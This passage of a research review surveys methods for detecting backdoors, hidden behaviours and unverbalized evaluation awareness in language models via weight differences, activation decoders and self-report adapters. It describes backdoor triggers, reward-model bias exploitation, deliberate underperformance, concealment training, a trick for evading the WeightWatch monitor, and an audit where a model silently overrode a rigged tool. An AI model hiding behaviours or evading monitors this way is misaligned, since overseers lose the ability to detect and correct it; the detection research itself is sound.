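3. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

Suppose a direction is (1, 1)/√2 and its cosine similarity with activations on ordinary text has stayed between −0.3 and 0.5. A token with the activation (3, 1) has a similarity of 4/√20, or 0.89, which is outside that range, so WeightWatch flags the input. WeightWatch needs no examples of the behaviour being looked for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples, and using the top principal component requires enough unlabelled examples for the behaviour to stand out.

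A new ordinary input is equally likely to have any rank among the n values seen so far for a direction, so it has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, which is about 5% for 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations. The false alarm rates in the tests were much lower, probably because an unusual text tends to be extreme in many directions at once.

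Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains a secret trigger. They also tested models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a subject. For the unlearned models, they tried to detect questions about that subject.

| What the fine-tuning did | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
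| Backdoor, LoRA, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, several alternative triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor, all weights trained | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor, planted through human feedback data | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning of harmful content | 95% | 0.90% |

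The abstract's claim that the method stops "up to 100%" of attacks is correct, but the introduction's claim that it flags 93% to 100% in all nine backdoor set-ups leaves out the 67% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary chats. When they repeated the experiment with made-up trigger words, WeightWatch flagged more of the prompts before the model began to answer (53% instead of 27%), but the final figure rose only to 70%, so common trigger words explain little of the shortfall.

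The results also depend on how the test models were made. In an earlier version of the study, poor training data left the fully fine-tuned models partly incoherent, and WeightWatch caught only 56% of the attacks for one type of trigger and 73% for another. With better data, these figures rose to 100% and 93%.

The unlearning experiments are the most relevant to latent knowledge. WeightWatch can flag an input, and it can also remove the suspicious direction u from the activation a by replacing a with a − (a·u)u. In the model trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking, this restored 77% of the original performance on biology questions and 39% on hacking questions. The unlearning had hidden much of this knowledge without erasing it, and the weight difference was enough to recover it. Unlearning was much harder to reverse in the Harry Potter model, although WeightWatch recognised most questions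 about the books.

Decomposing weights can also be used to look for changes nobody has described. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models, and a language model summarised the conversations that were most extreme along each direction. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, while OLMo and Llama had one or two each. In a separate test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. None of OLMo's directions was labelled as political, although 2% to 4% of its fine-tuning data was political. A subject can be common in the data without producing a strong direction, and a direction can be labelled only if some conversation in the sample activates it.

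Someone who wants to evade WeightWatch could reorder the numbers in a model's activations and adjust the weights to match. The model would behave the same, but subtracting the base model's weights would give a meaningless result. The unusually large weight difference would reveal this trick.

### Keeping only the strongest component

Rank truncation, a method from 2026, also uses SVD but changes the model instead of monitoring it. It replaces every weight difference with its strongest component and adds the results to the base model. Researchers then ask the new model about itself. In the two-by-two example, truncation would keep the rows (3, −3) and (3, −3) and discard the rest.

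Its developers tested the method on AuditBench, whose 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. In one adapter (the set of corrections that LoRA trains) that they examined, most of the matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They asked each truncated model 15 general questions, such as what habit it would avoid mentioning in a "private confession box". GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The developers repeated the experiment nine times.

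One of the models praises the work of researchers from Anthropic but responds normally to other users. With the full weight difference, its reply was that it sometimes hedges too much. With the truncated difference, its reply was that it may be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations. This second reply also included a suggestion to test the model with different personas.

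The results depended almost entirely on how the behaviour was implanted. GPT-5 succeeded with 85% to 98% of the models trained on invented documents, but with only 18% to 38% of those trained on conversation transcripts. The latter rates are about the same as with ordinary chat, or worse. The overall average was higher than that of any tool in the original benchmark, but the comparison is loose because the original investigator was a different model and the other tools did not need the base model.

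The developers suggest that the strongest component holds the planted behaviour and the weaker ones hold the effect of the training against confession, so truncation removes the concealment. They have not verified this and call it speculative, since nothing in the theory of gradient descent requires two behaviours to end up in separate components. One test would be to keep only the second component and see whether the model became secretive without acquiring the planted behaviour.

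The gap between documents and transcripts has another possible explanation that does not depend on such separation. Before any training against confession, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour 59% of the time, and those trained on transcripts only 10.5%. The documents describe the behaviour, while the transcripts only demonstrate it. Even if truncation removed the concealment perfectly, models trained on transcripts would rarely confess. The adapters trained on transcripts also had higher stable ranks, so both factors may contribute.

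AuditBench suits the method because each model has exactly one hidden behaviour. The developers also tried a model trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, such as a preference for numbers with a decimal point ("do 15.0 push-ups"). Its weight differences had much higher stable ranks. With one component, the investigator identified none of the biases. With two components, it identified three. With three components, it again identified three and also began to suspect that reward models were involved. It could identify at most ten biases because it was allowed only ten guesses.

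### Training a model to describe its own weight difference

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, have the model put the difference into words. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, requires a large collection of fine-tuned models whose changes are already known. They train a single extra adapter that works with all of them. When they add it to one of these models, the weights become

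W_base + ΔW + adapter

and they ask, for example, "What topic were you trained on?" Training adjusts the adapter until the answers are right for every ΔW in the collection. They then add the same adapter to a model it has never been combined with.

In the first test, each of 4,760 models kept mentioning a particular topic, such as American basketball, only if the prompt began with the right code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. In the second test, each model had learned to write 100 news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce a headline that the model had never seen. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives average scores for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

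| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter is very good at its own task and almost useless at the other. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, but these adapters got none of the 100 codes right on any of five models. Naming the code may be harder because the model has to work backwards from a mechanism that recognises it, whereas to name the topic it only has to start doing what it would do after the code.

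A larger and more varied collection of models helps with the first problem. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose behaviours ranged from harmless quirks to dangerous advice. They added a second stage of training that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. With the resulting adapter, an investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its AuditBench investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58% for their best tool, so the adapter's true lead may be smaller.

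With the adapter, an open copy of the model with 52 reward-model biases revealed 16 of them in response to 100 questions, compared with two without the adapter. The adapter's answers never mentioned that the biases all served to please a reward model. Shenoy and colleagues also report many false alarms. When the adapter was applied to two models that deliberately perform badly in tests, 33% of answers reported such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of answers from models that don't deliberately perform badly. With the adapter added, the original model often reported behaviours from the adapter's training collection.

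The adapter probably doesn't have to teach the model much. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, a rank-one adapter in a single layer performed 69% as well as a full adapter that changed every layer. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already has information about its own behaviour and needs only a small change to report it.

All these behaviours were planted on purpose. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, and measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's compliance with harmful requests. They trained adapters to identify whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud. Their new type of adapter receives the base layer's output and the fine-tuning's contribution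 as separate inputs.

When both the models and the categories were new, the adapter was right 56% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 52% on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Always giving the most common answer from the training set would have scored 48% and 51%, so the adapter generalized somewhat to Qwen but almost not at all to Gemma. When only the categories were new, a simple probe on the activations did slightly better than the adapter on average. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has no clear advantage over a probe at classification, though a probe can't describe what changed in words.

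### Rotating weights to steer towards honesty

SVD can also decompose a model's own weights, with no base model to subtract. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, uses it to adjust how honest a model is. The strongest components of each matrix become

W′(α) = U(S + αΔS)R(α)Vᵀ

where V holds the input directions, S the singular values and U the output directions. R(α) rotates the input directions, so each component responds to slightly different activations but still writes to the same place. ΔS changes the strength of the components. Setting α to 1 steers the model one way, setting it to −1 reverses the rotation, and setting it to 0 restores the original weights.

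The training data are 800 contrast pairs. The two prompts in each pair differ in one word, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", and continue with the same text. The prompts stop before the model answers, so nobody has to label answers as good or bad. Training adjusts a rotation so that it moves the activations one way along the difference between the two prompts when α is 1 and the opposite way when α is −1. It also limits how far the model's output may change, which keeps the text coherent. The random starting point determines which sign of α means "honest", so Clark needs a few validation examples to find out.

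The test consists of 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values. The main score runs from 0 to 100. It counts answers that change in the intended direction, subtracts those that change in the wrong direction, and penalises changes to unrelated answers. On the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the method scored 31.2 ± 5.3 over three random seeds. Telling the model to be honest or dishonest scored 4.5, and a carefully written prompt scored 13.0.

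These figures are less reliable than they appear. In the experiment that removed parts of the method one at a time, the complete method scored only 21.4 ± 5.5 on the same model, also over three seeds, a drop larger than either margin. Steering also changed the answers to 47% of the control questions, which cover topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours and should not have been affected. Steering towards friendliness scored 12.8 ± 15.1. With the same default settings, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored only 5.5. A search for better settings raised the 12-billion-parameter version to 43.9, but the best result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama was only 9.4.

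As Clark points out, steering tests what the model uses, which probing alone can't do, but it alters a tendency. A dilemma such as whether to tell a white lie to avoid blame has no factual answer inside the model for steering to uncover. If steering makes the model answer "no" more often, it has made the model more inclined to favour honesty, but it hasn't shown whether any particular statement is true.

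Steering the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 towards honesty raised the average log-odds of the correct answer to arithmetic questions from 0.1 to 0.7. But it also raised the score on questions about arbitrary preferences, which have no correct answer, from 1.8 to 3.0, so the steering may simply have made the model favour certain replies. A better test would be to steer one of the Bob models and count how many of its false sums it corrects.

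### Splitting a whole model into parts

SVD requires the components of a matrix to be at right angles, but there is no reason to expect a network's knowledge to be organised that way. The network may also use more separate mechanisms than a matrix has rows. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore use training to search for the components. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components plus a small remainder. These components can lie at any angle to each other, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

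A second network predicts how much the model needs each piece for a given token, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Training makes these values as small as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same when the unneeded pieces are weakened or removed. This must hold for any combination of removals, including those chosen to do the most damage. If two pieces cancel each other out, for example, removing both changes nothing but removing only one ruins the output, so the method has to count both as needed.

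Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the largest Llama models discussed here. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, and the model used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 for each token. Many of the pieces have a recognisable role. The *Paper Summary* by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, describes one that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ":(". The researchers rewrote this piece by hand so that it always leads to the letter "o", and the model then turned its emoticons into shocked faces without further training.

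They also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. One path carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and another detects that "lost" is often followed by a pronoun. Six pieces alone raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, but they are not a complete explanation, because the probability falls below 0.0005 when an adversary chooses which of the other pieces to switch back on. An explanation with 150 pieces withstands this interference better, though the probability still drops to 0.443.

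The decomposition is also only approximate. With only the pieces it marks as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. The output changes only moderately under a brief adversarial search, but a search eight times as long breaks it completely. Goodfire expects the method to need further changes before it works on larger models.

### From a weight difference to a truth value

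A weight difference alone cannot show whether the diamond is still in the SmartVault, because the matrix is the same whatever the question. The answer depends on the activations the statement produces when it passes through the model. WeightWatch combines the weight difference with activations, but its score measures how strongly an input activates what fine-tuning changed. In the Harry Potter model, it would probably flag both a true sentence about Hogwarts and a false one. The adapters can generate answers in words, but they were trained only on questions about the model's own behaviour.

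Weight methods can still help indirectly. If fine-tuning taught a model to hide something, removing the right part of the weight change may let it answer an ordinary question truthfully, as partly happened with the hazardous biology. This requires an earlier version of the model that had the knowledge and did not hide it. Most knowledge comes from pre-training, and a human simulator could arise without a separate training stage that taught it to deceive, in which case there would be no honest version to subtract. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried WeightWatch without subtracting a base model's weights. It detected every attack on some models and did little better than chance on others.

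## Translating activations into words

Diff Interpretation Tuning describes a change in weights in words. Researchers would like to do the same with activations, because a probe measures only what they fitted it to measure. A truth probe might give a low score to the claim that the diamond is still in the SmartVault, but that score can't show who took it. Researchers also have to know what they are looking for. If a model has a hidden instruction to imitate a famous person, they would need a list of candidates and labelled examples of each to identify that person with linear probes.

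The simplest alternative needs no training. Researchers take an activation from the middle of the target model (the model under study), insert it into a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and let a copy of the model continue the text. Patchscopes (2024) works this way. The approach is brittle because a model's early layers normally receive token vectors, which are quite different from middle-layer activations.

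### Decoders that answer questions

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained the copy to read activations, using 16,732 examples. A typical example starts with an instruction to be a pirate, followed by a question about the colour of the sky. The target model replies "It be blue, matey", and another language model writes questions and answers about the exchange, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The copy, now called the decoder, receives the question and the target's activations from layer 15. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter to make the right answer more probable.

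A decoder given the activations from the instruction could simply read off the word "pirate". Pan and colleagues therefore often gave it only the activations from the question about the sky, which still contain information about the instruction because attention has moved it to later tokens.

In one test, the target model imitated one of 25 scientists. The decoder had to name the assistant's most famous discovery from the activations on the user's messages, and GPT-4 matched its answer to a scientist. This method was 18.7 points more accurate than having GPT-4 read the whole conversation, including the model's replies. On an easier list that included politicians and fictional characters, the lead was only 2.7 points. An untrained decoder scored more than 75 points below the trained one on both lists.

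Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, including whether a statement is true, and a task in which the decoder predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. A prompt for the resulting oracle might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks reserves a place for an activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software changes the vector h at each of these places to

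h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

where v is an activation from the target model. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), then h′ is (3, 9). Rescaling v to the length of h lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models, whose activations the oracles had not been trained on. The oracle named the secret Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box technique. For the encoded instructions, the rates were 59% and 52%, but the best black-box techniques had revealed those instructions more than 90% of the time.

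An oracle nearly always gives an answer, even when it has little evidence, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented details and vagueness among the main problems, and proposes giving the oracle activations from several layers and training it on text the target model wrote. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed. Averaging the two results cancels any preference for the option that comes last.

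### Natural language autoencoders

Training a decoder on questions requires examples with known answers, and a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems by not asking questions. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The better the reconstruction, the better the score:

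fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean activation would score 0.

Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and describes what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the descriptions. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4.
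2. The verbalizer describes new activations, and reinforcement learning favours descriptions that lead to smaller errors. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions. The final scores are 0.6 to 0.8.

The second stage doesn't directly reward a description for being true or readable, so the two modules could develop a private code. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs produced garbled text even as the score rose. To check for this in the finished system, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

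They also ran five tests on information they knew the activations should contain. Performance improved during training, though on one classification test it rose only from 83% to 86%. Many details in the descriptions were false, and training did not make these errors rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

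Another experiment tested whether descriptions capture something that affects the model's behaviour. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when a random vector was added. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and could not be reproduced through the public version of the model.

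### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the verbalizer's output well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The auditors therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

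In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how components of the activations affect an output, supported this. They showed that a component for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and that the earlier answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

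The audit also looked for cases where the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its response, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

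To measure this more widely, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a response as aware if another model judged that at least one description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

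Because nobody can check these rates against what the model actually believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rates changed as expected. They were generally higher on evaluations than in real use, and rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered them or left them unchanged. But a verbalizer that only inferred the kind of text would produce the same pattern. Steering gives stronger evidence because it leaves the prompts unchanged. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

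The measure counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model can recognise a familiar type of problem without believing that it is being tested. On the blackmail scenario, the measure found less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

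Anthropic also tried the method on the original version of the model with 52 reward-model biases, which is based on Claude Haiku 3.5. It reports that an investigating agent with an autoencoder but no access to the training data discovered the motive behind the biases in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without an autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agent found. It mainly helped the agent connect a habit, such as putting chocolate in recipes, to the idea of pleasing a reward model.

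### Reporting through a second persona

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) have the model report on itself. They train a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model answers a user. Afterwards, the software turns the adapter on and adds a special token and an instruction to review the answer honestly. The model, now acting as an "honest persona", writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL, and the software deletes the review before the conversation continues. The adapter therefore can't affect the answers users see.

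To make the training data, they gave models the same task with a neutral prompt and with one that encouraged misconduct. For instance, the second prompt might tell a model to assess an essay without upsetting its author. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two answers and wrote the reviews. It had both prompts and both answers, and so had more information than someone reading a single answer. The collection has 28,321 examples from six models on 11 topics.

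The main test used the open copy of the model with 52 biases, which is based on Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the answers showed a bias. The table gives the percentage of answers that each reviewer judged correctly.

| Reviewer | Source of training answers | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model, no adapter | – | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary Llama, no adapter | – | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
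| Adapter on for the whole text | Ordinary Llama | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Adapter on for the whole text | Biased model | 96.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Adapter on only for the review | Ordinary Llama | 78.0 | 91.5 | 84.8 |
| Adapter on only for the review | Biased model | 96.6 | 78.0 | 87.3 |

In their abstract, Dietz and colleagues compare an accuracy of 96%, averaged over biased and clean answers, with a baseline near 0% that covers only biased answers. The baseline is 50% when averaged over both. They also describe the biases as invisible to outside reviewers, but the ordinary Llama flagged almost half of the biased answers without being told about the biases.

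An important missing control is to train the same adapter on the ordinary Llama, which would show how much of the improvement comes from learning to review answers and how much from the biased model's knowledge. The written reviews suggest that this knowledge matters. They often mention particular biases that appeared in none of the adapter's training examples, and in many cases they name the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned them.

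The best results come with the adapter on for the whole text, but the model then processes the conversation again with altered weights, so the persona isn't working from the activations that produced the answer. Turning the adapter on only for the review gives the persona access to the original activations, but it then either misses more biased answers or raises more false alarms.

On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the adapter was 90.6% accurate on topics left out of training, compared with 81.0% for linear probes. It did very badly on fabricated statistics unless its training data included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case there may be no hidden knowledge to report.

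The researchers also tried to separate a model's knowledge of its own reasoning from cues in the text. They swapped the system prompts, so that the prompt encouraging misconduct accompanied the well-behaved answer and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points for a Gemma model trained and tested on its own answers, and by 4.5 points when the answers came from a Qwen model. Gemma had no access to the reasoning behind Qwen's answers, so the researchers attribute the 4.5 points to surface cues and the remaining 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. This subtraction assumes that surface cues are equally helpful in both sets of answers, which may not be true.

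### Is the decoder guessing?

Fluent descriptions may come from the decoder's own knowledge. If an activation reveals that a text mentions Italy, a decoder can answer a question about Italy's currency without learning anything about what the target model knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with several controls.

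Li and colleagues first gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama the original text and the question, but no activations. It averaged 64% on six kinds of factual question that earlier studies had used to evaluate decoders. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' data also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answering from these reconstructions worked about as well as using the trained decoder on most of the questions. Success on such questions therefore shows only that the activations preserve the text.

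A stricter control teaches the target model facts that the decoder doesn't know. Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, then asked decoders about each person's country, favourite food and other attributes. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names. In another they were shuffled, and in a third the names and attributes were themselves made up. These are the accuracies for the country question:

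| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained decoder did well only when it could guess the answer from the name. In the last version, both methods also scored zero on the other five attributes. Li and colleagues then reversed the test by training the decoder, but not the target model, on the invented facts. A faithful decoder should have failed, but the trained one was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Guessing from a limited set of foods or games might explain part of this, but the decoder was clearly not reporting knowledge stored in the target model.

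Activation Oracles did somewhat better on a similar test with shuffled attributes. Accuracy was about 14% on open models (compared with 5% without training) and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the facts may not be readily available in the activations, because the target models answered open questions about them but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions. A low score therefore isn't always due to the decoder.

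The Taboo result is better evidence that oracles read activations. The secret word was not in the prompt, and the oracle came from the original model, which had never learned which word was secret. The oracle succeeded only 21% of the time, but it could not easily have got the word from the text or from its own knowledge.

LatentQA has had less support from later work. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports no score for LatentQA, an intended comparison, because the attempt to reproduce it from the published code and trained decoder failed.

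The evidence is mixed on whether natural language autoencoders read information from activations or guess it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five of their accuracy tests, so these tests can't rule out guessing. In the audit of the model with 52 biases, the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so it could have named the Oxford study from its own memory when an activation only suggested chocolate in a recipe. However, a verbalizer trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, although it often named individual biases. If the verbalizer's memory were the whole explanation, the layer should have mattered less. A cleaner test would start the verbalizer from a copy that had never learned about the study.

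### Evidence on introspection

A self-report raises the same doubt, because a model may give a plausible account of itself that is not based on its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by adding a vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything. Models could sometimes detect and name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

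A model might also answer yes because the added vector disrupts its output in general. *Introspection or entropy?* checks whether the vector also makes "yes" more likely on unrelated factual questions, and argues that current open models do not meet its criteria for introspection. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success by Lindsey's strict standard at any of the layers and strengths it tried. It also cites a replication in which models could detect that something was wrong but not identify the concept.

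In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of these experiments and repeated them on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that explanations other than introspection can account for much of the apparent success. Denials are also hard to interpret, because a model may deny having mental states as part of how it presents itself as an AI. Only the companies that make the most promising models can test them this way, so Shiller thinks those companies' researchers need to show that their models really are different.

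Self-reports can be useful even if models can't introspect. When the honest persona names the Oxford study, researchers can check the report against the training documents, whether the model inspected its own state or recalled a fact about its training. But if it reports that it meant to mislead a user, there may be no document to check, and the model could have guessed that motive from its own answer.

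## What a small evaluation set can and cannot show

Many tests of elicitation methods are small. Bürger and colleagues tried their lie detector on 104 role-play replies, and Clark estimated the effect of steering from three random seeds. Larger tests take a lot of work because somebody has to know the right answer to every question and sometimes also has to train a model to conceal the answers. A small test can still settle some questions, and simple arithmetic shows which ones.

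### Perfect scores on training data

A linear probe on Mistral 7B activations can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 statements if their activations are in general position, meaning they have no special alignment. With 8,194 such statements, it can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings. In two dimensions, a straight line can fit every labelling of three points in general position and 14 of the 16 labellings of four.

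Many studies have far fewer examples than that. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes on 100 prompts, with 8,192 numbers per activation, to predict whether a model's reply would go off course. Such a probe reaches 100% accuracy on its training data whether or not the activations contain any relevant information, so only held-out scores count as evidence.

### The margin of error on a held-out score

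Suppose a probe gets 18 of 20 held-out statements right. Guessing would do this well only about twice in 10,000 tries, so the probe has almost certainly learned something that goes with truth in statements of this kind. Its exact accuracy is much less certain. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

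(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share correct, n is the number of items and z is 1.96. For 18 of 20 it runs from 70% to 97%. The simpler formula in most textbooks, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down on a test this small:

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77–103% | 70–97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% |
| 180 of 200 | 86–94% | 85–93% |

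Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with a known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand. For 18 correct answers out of 20, the two intervals are almost identical.

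AUROC is just as uncertain. If a probe's scores are unrelated to truth, the standard deviation of its AUROC on a test with t true and f false statements is √((t + f + 1) / (12tf)). With ten of each, this is 0.13, so a useless probe would often score anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76. With 100 of each, the range narrows to between 0.42 and 0.58.

All these calculations assume that the researchers fixed the probe before looking at the test results and that the items are independent. Small studies often break both assumptions.

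### Choosing the best layer

A probe that guesses gets at least 14 of 20 right about 5.8% of the time. If researchers try 32 layers, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one useless layer reaches 14 is

1 − (1 − 0.058)³² ≈ 0.85

A larger test makes this much less of a problem. With 200 items, the best of 32 useless layers would typically score about 57%.

Layers are not independent in practice, since each one adds to the vector it receives and neighbouring layers have similar activations. If all 32 layers gave identical answers, the chance of a useless method reaching 14 of 20 on at least one layer would stay at 6%. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, estimated the effective number of independent layers in 15 models from an earlier study and got figures from 4 to 44.5. The chance is about 21% with 4 independent layers and about 93% with 44.5.

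Researchers can allow for this without estimating the number. They shuffle the labels, repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and record the best score. After many shuffles, they have the range of best scores that the procedure produces when the labels mean nothing. They need to use the same shuffle at every layer, as *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) does with probes on protein data, because the errors of different layers then stay as correlated as in the real test. The p-value is

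p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real score) / (1 + number of shuffles)

*Excess Separability* (2026) uses this formula to look for signs that a model saw a benchmark in training. It notes that shuffling has another advantage over resampling a finished probe's scores, because refitting the probe after each shuffle captures the variation that comes from training it.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* applied the shuffled-label test to a truth direction fitted on 45 pairs of statements, with 29 layers to choose from. When the labels were shuffled, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of shuffles. The real direction reached 0.938. None of the 200 shuffles matched that score, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

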